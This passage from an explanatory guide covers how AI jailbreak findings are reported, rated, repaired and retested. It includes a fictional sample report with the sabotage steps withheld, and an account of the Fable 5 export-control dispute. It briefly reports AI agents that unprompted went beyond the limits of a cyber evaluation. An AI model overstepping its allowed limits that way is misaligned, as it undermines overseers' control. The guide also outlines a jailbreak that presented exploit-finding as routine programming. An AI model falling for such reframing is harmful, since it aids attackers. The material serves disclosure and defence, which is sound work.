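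The reporter can download the file and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers and sends the report through the recipients' software interfaces or official email addresses. The boiler firm should check the list of recipients carefully. A public database may be suitable for a description of the finding, but the exact request shouldn't appear in a report that may reach dozens of organisations.

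FLARE-AI could save testers from entering the same information repeatedly, but nobody has yet measured its effect on how many flaws people report or how quickly companies fix them. The evidence so far comes from security researchers who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments helped remove confusing terms and improve the fields for uploaded files. These trials help show whether people can complete the form, but not whether a company acts sooner on a FLARE-AI report than on a clear email.

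FLARE-AI's effect will also depend on which organisations join. Several have agreed to receive reports through it, but smaller developers may find it harder to connect their systems. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for particular regulators, so a company can't rely on it to meet a legal duty to report an incident.

### A model report

The following report is for the boiler finding. It leaves out the make of boiler, the steps and the exact request. Harrow Testing, Example AI, Example Cloud and the model are fictional.

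| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Subject | Safety report: sabotage instructions, harmful content withheld |
| Reporter | Harrow Testing, Ireland, under its testing contract with Example AI. The attached sheet gives a contact, a deputy and an encryption key. |
| Finding | Example-4 gave six steps for disabling a safety device on an industrial boiler. The request used plain wording. |
| Rule and expected behaviour | Example AI's usage policy forbids help with sabotage. The model should have refused. |
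| System | Example-4, version of 1 September 2026, with default settings, standard filters and no tools. |
| Access | Ordinary API account through Example Cloud, European region. |
| Time | First seen on 16 September 2026 at 14:12 UTC. An attached list gives the time and request number of every run. |
| Frequency | The model began to comply in 60 of 100 fresh sessions (95% interval: 50% to 69%). This count leaves out the original answer. |
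| Accuracy | A boiler engineer read ten complete answers and judged seven workable (95% interval: 40% to 89%). |
| Breadth | Probably narrow. The model refused 29 of 30 earlier requests about other equipment. Harrow Testing has not tried the boiler wording on other machines. |
| Uplift | Estimated on 17 September 2026. A public manual contains four of the six steps, and an open model gave a vague answer with one error. The new answer would add little for a trained technician but might help a novice a good deal. |
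| Harm and publicity | Harrow Testing knows of no harm and has found no public copy of the request. It has not told any other company, including Example Cloud. |
| Withheld material | Harrow Testing holds the request, the answers and the engineer's notes in an encrypted store. It will send what Example AI needs through a secure channel. |
| Requests | Please acknowledge this report by 23 September, name a recipient for the sensitive material, and check whether your logs contain the answers. |
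| Publication | Harrow Testing would like to publish a summary without the steps and wishes to discuss the timing. |

Harrow Testing sends the report on Friday 18 September, so it asks for an acknowledgment within three business days. It chose the period in which Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws, but Example AI doesn't have to meet that deadline unless the contract requires it.

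Anthropic's website policy and bounty rules both ask for enough detail to replicate a safety problem, so a busy reader might dismiss a report that withholds the request as impossible to check. The request numbers reduce this risk if the provider keeps logs. In case it doesn't, the firm should offer in its first message to send the request as soon as someone supplies a secure channel.

The report also separates what the firm measured from what it estimated. Example AI can check the figure of 60 in 100 against its logs, but it may disagree with the engineer about how much the answer would help a novice. If a form requires a single severity rating, the firm should choose one and explain it in the description. It shouldn't inflate the rating to attract attention, because the provider will probably compare the rating with the evidence and may then trust the firm's next report less.

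If the firm finds another harmful answer with a different cause, it should write a separate report. In its disclosure rules, Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, and separate reports are easier to send to different teams. Several wordings that exploit the same weakness belong in one report, since the provider can probably address them all with one fix.

The firm's staff should write the report, because a chatbot might add a claim that the tests don't support. In its public bounty, Anthropic may close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or only theoretical. The boiler engineer should also check the final text for accuracy and for any detail that would help a reader reconstruct the missing steps.

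## What the provider does with the report

When Harrow Testing's report on the boiler answer arrives, someone at Example AI has to acknowledge it, reproduce the finding, look for earlier reports, rate the severity, block the behaviour, repair it, test the repair and write back. Providers publish a good deal about their filters but much less about how they handle individual reports.

### Acknowledging the report

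Someone who has read the report should acknowledge it and name the team that now has it. That person should also have someone preserve the relevant logs the same day, because Harrow sent request numbers instead of the answers. If Example AI keeps data for 30 days, as Anthropic does for some of its traffic, the answer from 16 September will be gone by mid-October.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was creating a team to watch "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock. It didn't list the channels, so a tester can't tell whether they include the email inbox that would receive a boiler report. The route is clearer for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which go to the separate HackerOne programme. Anyone can submit to it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak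 Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

Some reports never get a human reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The two also tried Google's in-product feedback button, which gave them no acknowledgement and no way to track their report.

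One unanswered email doesn't show how often companies ignore reports. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, has had a better but uneven experience. Developers listen to him, but they dispute the severity of the problems, set the repair timetable alone and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues. This is plausible, but they cite no report that a company ignored for this reason.

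### Reproducing the finding

Anthropic's public security bounty doesn't pay for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. Example AI can fill in some missing detail by looking up the request numbers and checking things Harrow couldn't see, such as which filters ran and how they scored the answer. It may be unclear at first whether the fault is in the model or in the software around it, so it helps if the safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, as OpenAI's do.

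If Example AI sends the boiler request 20 times and gets 20 refusals, it shouldn't close the report. The low end of Harrow's interval for the success rate was about 50%, and even at that rate, 20 refusals out of 20 would happen by chance only about one time in a million. The two sides probably tested different setups, perhaps with another version of the model or a different filter setting at Example Cloud. Example AI should repeat the test through the reseller with the logged settings.

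Once Example AI has reproduced the harmful output, it can use the same wording to ask about other machines, a test that Harrow deliberately did not run. If the model also explains how to sabotage pumps and lifts, a filter for boiler questions won't be enough.

Triage staff also have to decide whether the report is a duplicate. A sensible test is whether one repair would close both reports. A duplicate may not earn a bounty, but the provider should still count it. If three people independently find the same failure within a month, others can probably find it too, so the provider should treat it as more urgent. If staff had marked the earlier report as fixed, the new one suggests that the repair has failed, and they should reopen the case.

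### Rating the severity

Providers usually rate severity themselves. Anthropic, for example, uses an internal rubric in its model safety bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to rate findings too low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says it considers universal jailbreaks the most urgent failures and worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. It reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will soon find it too much work. This is a good argument about long attacks, but it doesn't apply to the boiler finding, because one answer contains all six steps.

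#### The draft framework from Anthropic and its partners

In June 2026, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing to draft a shared framework for rating jailbreaks. The project gives trusted organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model for defensive security work. Anthropic has since published an early draft of the framework, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

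Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many tasks and targets |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
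| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance if no repair is likely soon or a single output is dangerous enough on its own. SecurityBrief UK reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (a standard attack on databases), taken from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

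The draft doesn't set a response time for any level. The closest Anthropic comes is a promise in its June announcement to begin temporary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity" for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. It sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft that needs more work before it can become an agreed standard.

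The rule against lowering a total limits one kind of manipulation, but a company that wants a low rating can still give low scores on the four axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework and would add an appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often it did so.

The CJS scale covers cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to the boiler finding if a person disables the cut-off by hand. Scored on the same four axes, the finding would probably get a middling total.

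Another published scale weighs different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score from 0 to 10 as

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV is the share of tested vendors affected and BM the share of tested models. The other two terms cover how well the method adapts to new subjects and how dangerous the output is. Suppose a jailbreak gets full marks on those two but affects only one vendor of five and one model of ten. It scores 6.65. The number of vendors isn't one of Anthropic's four axes, so the same jailbreak could be near the top of one list and in the middle of another.

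### Choosing a repair

Example AI will probably need a quick block first and a more lasting fix later. The speeds in this table are rough estimates because providers rarely publish the actual figures.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the known request | Hours | That wording and close variants | Few false alarms, but users can reword the request |
| Classifier update | Days to weeks | All traffic that passes through the classifier | Blocks or delays harmless requests |
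| Further training | Weeks or longer | The new version of the model, wherever it runs | Can change how the model answers other questions |
| Account action | Minutes to days | One customer or user | Leaves the flaw in place and may hit innocent users |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses it | Stops legitimate use as well |

#### Classifier updates

A provider can update a safety classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in under three weeks, but the update caused more false alarms during routine coding.

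An update may not cover all of a provider's models. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. This activity differs between models, so OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each one. It uses them on Sol and Terra but not on Luna, the cheapest of the three. Example AI should therefore check every model it sells, along with the copies that Example Cloud runs.

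False alarms are the main drawback of filtering requests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful.

A second check can reduce the number of harmless requests that are blocked. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether the answer breaks the rules. In the example, suppose a second check clears 95% of the harmless requests that the filter flagged and keeps blocking 98% of the harmful ones. Together, the two checks stop 97 harmful requests and block about 2,500 harmless ones. Two more harmful requests get through than with the filter alone, and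 some users have to wait for the second check. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) noted that some legitimate requests might be blocked or delayed during the model's preview while OpenAI refined its safeguards.

Real filters can miss much more than 1%. On test sets that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, its complete monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It would probably do better on ordinary traffic, where many harmful requests are less subtle.

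#### Account action

A determined user can also retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 10%. Suspending accounts can therefore make a filter much more effective, provided the user can't open another one.

Instead of banning an account, OpenAI says it may monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking or limit its access to advanced biology and cyber capabilities. A business with many users can attach an identifier to each user's requests so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the others.

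Example AI should also search its logs for other customers who asked the boiler question before the block, since some may need a closer look, though others may just have been curious. Example AI should preserve the logs early for this reason too. The search may be impossible for customers whose data it doesn't keep.

#### Further training

Training can teach the model itself to refuse, so that the repair no longer depends on a filter, but it is harder to target. OpenAI reports that the share of unsafe answers to severe biology prompts, measured without the models' filters, rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrong refusals of harmless biology questions fell from 8.3% to 1.1% between the same two models. Because these are different models, the figures don't isolate the effect of safety training. But one kind of error can rise while the other falls, so a provider has to measure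 both after a change.

A newer model can also improve on one subject and get worse on others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biological jailbreaks that expert-guided searches had found in Grok 4.3. In every other subject tested, it had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Before telling a reporter that a problem is "fixed in the next version", a provider should therefore run the old tests on that version.

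#### Withdrawal

If the harmful answers depend on a particular feature, such as web browsing or image generation, the provider can switch it off for everyone. This is quick and hard to evade, but it also stops the feature's harmless uses. It makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and users can easily do without the feature for a few days. The boiler answer came from the model with no tools, so Example AI has no feature to switch off, and withdrawing the whole model would be out of proportion to a narrow failure.

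### What a retest can prove

Example AI updates its classifier and invites Harrow to try again. Harrow sends the original request in 299 fresh sessions, and the model gives no harmful answer in any of them. If the true success rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *r*)²⁹⁹

At *r* = 1%, the chance is 4.95%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. Harrow can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1%. It needed all 299 sessions, because with 298 the chance would be just over 5%.

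| Fresh attempts, none successful | Success rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the harmful output never appears, the one-sided upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 of 299 goes up to 1.3%.

If one of the 299 attempts had succeeded, the limit would have been about 1.6%. Harrow couldn't then keep testing until it had 299 failed attempts in a row, because it has to fix the number of attempts in advance, as in its first test. It would have to report the success and agree on a new test.

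The result covers only the original request, on that version of the model, through that route. A user who rewords the request may still get the answer. To test for this, Harrow could write 60 rewordings before the repair, give Example AI 30 to work with and keep back the other 30. If none of the unseen 30 works, at most about 10% of similar wordings do, with 95% confidence. Running each one ten times would better estimate how often that wording works, but the sample would still contain only 30 wordings. The calculation assumes that Harrow's rewordings resemble those that other people would try.

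After hundreds of sabotage requests, the provider's systems might move Harrow's account into a stricter setting. This would spoil a retest, because Harrow would see refusals that an ordinary customer wouldn't. Example AI should confirm that the account has default settings. Harrow should also mix in ordinary questions about boiler maintenance to check whether the account is unusually strict and whether Example AI's repair blocks harmless requests. It should record which model answers, since some providers send blocked requests to another model. When the filters block a request to Fable 5, for example, Anthropic passes it to an older model.

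OpenAI reports one retest of its own on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After further repairs, the figure was 0%. OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks the 0% is based on, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate.

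### What bounties have found

A bounty tests a provider's safeguards against many people at once, but its results depend heavily on the rules. In Anthropic's first large trial of its classifiers, reported in early 2025, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but that version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

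Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A clean test result for one version of a safeguard may therefore not hold for the next. The public participants weren't necessarily more skilled than the first group, because they faced a different filter and different questions.

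The later programmes have published more about their rules than their results. Anthropic's current bounty tests live classifiers instead of a prototype, but its programme page doesn't give the number of participants, the number of successful jailbreaks or the repair times. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether a month with little news of jailbreaks means the safeguards held or few people tried to break them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long each took to repair.

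### The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol before and around its launch in summer 2026. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 has no separate report on these tests, so the public account is in OpenAI's system card.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. AISI often developed the jailbreaks within hours, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable.

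**When OpenAI knew.** AISI reported jailbreaks during the tests, and OpenAI changed the system between rounds. OpenAI doesn't give the dates of these reports.

Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. It makes a stronger claim about four private testing organisations, which had access from 3 June, saying that it mitigated all their findings before launch.

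OpenAI gives no results from AISI rerunning the old jailbreaks on the final version, but it says AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The fixes seem to have blocked particular jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

There was a similar gap with the previous model, GPT-5.5. AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder, but a configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking OpenAI's final fix.

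These results seem to conflict with *AI Security Leaderboard*, which found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 with either of its two search methods. AISI probably succeeded partly because it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers don't have this help, so they would probably need more time than "within hours" suggests. The leaderboard also counted a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one subject. AISI's results show that jailbreaks existed even though the leaderboard's searches found none.

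AISI has had similar experiences with other models. In December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although for some models its experts needed more time than before to find them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them.

On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about a separate finding on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July, AI agents went beyond the limits of the test. AISI identified 19 such cases in 122 runs. Two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agents did this unprompted, so the finding isn't evidence about jailbreaks or their repair.

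Outside testers may get fewer chances to check repairs on future models. An interviewee told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026) that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have only five days. Five days leaves little time to report a jailbreak, wait for a repair and test again. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that AISI wouldn't get access to the two companies' new models.

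### Replying to the reporter

Harrow needs a reply specific enough to compare with its own evidence. "We have addressed this issue" could mean that Example AI retrained the model, blocked one sentence or decided that the behaviour was acceptable.

In a useful reply, Example AI might say that it got the harmful answer in 57 of 100 sessions, found no earlier report, and, after trying the wording on 30 other machines, agrees that the failure is narrow. It would also give the date of the classifier update, say whether Example Cloud's copy has it yet, and report what still fails. If two of Harrow's 30 unseen rewordings still produce the six steps, Example AI should call the finding partly repaired and give a date for the next attempt.

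If Example AI instead rejects the report or decides not to repair the flaw, it should say which measurement or estimate it disputes. For example, if its engineer thinks the public manual already gives a novice enough help, the two engineers can compare notes through the secure channel. If Example AI says only that the flaw is "not severe enough," Harrow can't check that judgment and has no reason to change its mind.

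## When governments are told

The boiler answer is still between Harrow Testing and Example AI. The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't generally require either of them to tell a government about it, because nobody has been harmed, but either could choose to. In June 2026, the US government learned of a finding about Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and about a day later Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer.

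### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable ones, and the Act presumes a model is among them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

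A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The boiler answer hasn't led to any of these results. The word "indirectly" allows a longer chain of causes, but one of the results still has to happen. If a customer used the answer to disable a cut-off and the boiler killed someone, Example AI would probably have to report it, even though a person did the damage. The third result doesn't require physical harm, so a test that exposed a real person's private data might count. A provider should ask a lawyer about that case.

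The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines. A signatory has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

The code also comes close to requiring reports about some test results. Signatories give the AI Office a safety report on each model, and they must update it if they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could require an update even if only testers had used it. A narrow failure involving one make of boiler almost certainly wouldn't, because the code focuses on harm on a very large scale.

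#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two cover deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from loss of control over it. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For this third kind, the model must also have acted in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert help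 with a chemical weapon. The law would therefore not cover a fatal boiler accident.

The fourth kind, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to produce it, but deception revealed by a test of something else could create a duty to report. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't qualify, because the user is the one deceiving the model.

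#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered critical failures of a model's technical controls that gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak found in testing might have qualified. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, so developers probably won't have to report a harmful answer that only testers have seen.

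| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover a harmful answer seen only in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Generally no |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Generally no, but a grave finding may require an updated safety report |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No, unless the test happens to reveal dangerous deception |
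| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Probably no, with much the same exception |

#### What this means for an outside tester

All these duties fall on the company that develops or provides the model. An outside evaluator has none of them, so a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from reporting to a government. These agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, but no AI law requires Harrow to report the boiler answer. SB 53's whistleblower protection wouldn't help Harrow either, because it covers certain employees of the developer and not outside firms. Harrow's contract should therefore specify which government bodies Harrow may tell, and when.

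There is a reasonable case for limiting the duty to incidents. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a duty to report every harmful test result would overwhelm the agencies. But under the narrower duty, a government may get no official report of a dangerous flaw until someone has exploited it. Until then, it relies on what companies and testers choose to tell it, and on how they choose to do so. In the Fable 5 case, the information came through a series of phone calls.

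### How the Fable 5 finding reached the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use, but had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

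Amazon researchers then tested the safeguards. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest public account of their report. Its author, Katie Moussouris, founded the company and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She says the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when they presented the work as routine programming. Turning its output into scripts for testing the repairs then took several manual steps.

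Defenders need this kind of help, but attackers can use it too, because a model has to find a weakness before repairing it. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the finding on Thursday 11 June. Reporters disagree about how the conversation began. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy raised it on a call arranged for another purpose, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' sources say that Amazon called officials that night to share a report, and that at least five other companies called too.

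On Friday, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. They say they tried to persuade the company for 24 hours, but people close to Anthropic say the effort was much shorter and that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon. At 1 p.m., the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. US rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. By about 10 p.m., it had switched off both models for everyone.

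Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

#### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Amazon probably told Anthropic first, but reporters haven't established the date. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and place this before Jassy's call. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had written in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company.

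The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says instead that Amazon reported the jailbreak to the government before informing Anthropic. This account is weaker because it names no source for that claim and says Amazon's engineers handed over their report on 12 June, a day after the calls that other outlets describe.

Moussouris says Anthropic shared the report with her privately and that nobody expected the export controls, so Anthropic seems to have had the report before the order arrived. But she gives no date, and Amazon could have sent Anthropic the report after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

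Even on the account most favourable to Amazon, Anthropic had very little time. Herrera and Nolan say the researchers were testing the new model, released on Tuesday, and Jassy spoke to the White House on Thursday. A developer can sometimes reproduce a finding in two days, but can rarely train, test and install a new safety classifier that quickly.

### The dispute over the order

#### Anthropic's case

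In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It said the technique had uncovered a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that probably no provider could make a model that resisted every narrow one. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company.

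By 30 June, Anthropic had more detailed evidence. Three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The 12 June statement hadn't mentioned that demonstration.

These results support Anthropic's view of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but they are weaker evidence about what someone else might have obtained with the same technique. The researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, and several models may do equally well on easy problems while only the strongest can solve hard ones. A better test would have applied the technique to difficult code with no known flaws and compared Fable 5 with weaker models, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a test.

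The company also objected to the process, saying that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

#### The government's case

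Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and was "overly confident". The source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

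The government also disagreed about the danger. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Another told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. On this view, a hole in the strongest model's safeguards might lead to something worse than the demonstration, so it matters less that weaker models could repeat it. The government hasn't published a technical analysis that would let outsiders check this.

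Mistrust probably contributed to the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

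Choosing Moussouris as a reviewer may have made things worse. She had served on government advisory boards and helped create the Pentagon's bug bounty, but officials portrayed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

#### Amazon's case

Amazon has said very little about its reasons. Its spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that the company doesn't share details of such discussions. This fits the claim that officials had asked for feedback but doesn't confirm it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. They say it is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow.

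Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. The suspension hurt Amazon's investment and took a product away from its customers, which makes a plot against a rival less plausible. But outsiders can't rule out commercial motives, because Amazon hasn't explained why it went to the government or when it contacted Anthropic.

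#### What outside experts thought

Most outside experts whom reporters quoted opposed the order. Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, thought the request was ordinary defensive work. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Her experience makes her opinion on that question credible, though Anthropic chose her as its reviewer.

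Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. The letter said that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much security teams valued the models than of how serious this finding was.

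Others questioned the order. Reuters quoted Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who said it "was not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from doing research. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems, especially those available only through an API. API users never get a copy of the model, so it is harder to say what the company has exported.

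The blogger thezvi supported the government on a narrower point. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he argued that there had been no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. He thinks a government must be able to demand that a model go offline if it has a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. Both sides tended to merge the questions of whether the jailbreak was real and whether the model should come down. But Anthropic could have been right about the finding and still have been wise to pause the model for a few days while the two sides compared evidence.

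I would also object, on practical grounds, that a pause is easier to start than to end. Talks in Washington stalled within days, and it isn't clear what would have satisfied the officials. Willison quotes a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said it might come down to a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", but a company can't test its model against that standard.

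### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much it varied the wording, so the 99% doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a related technique.

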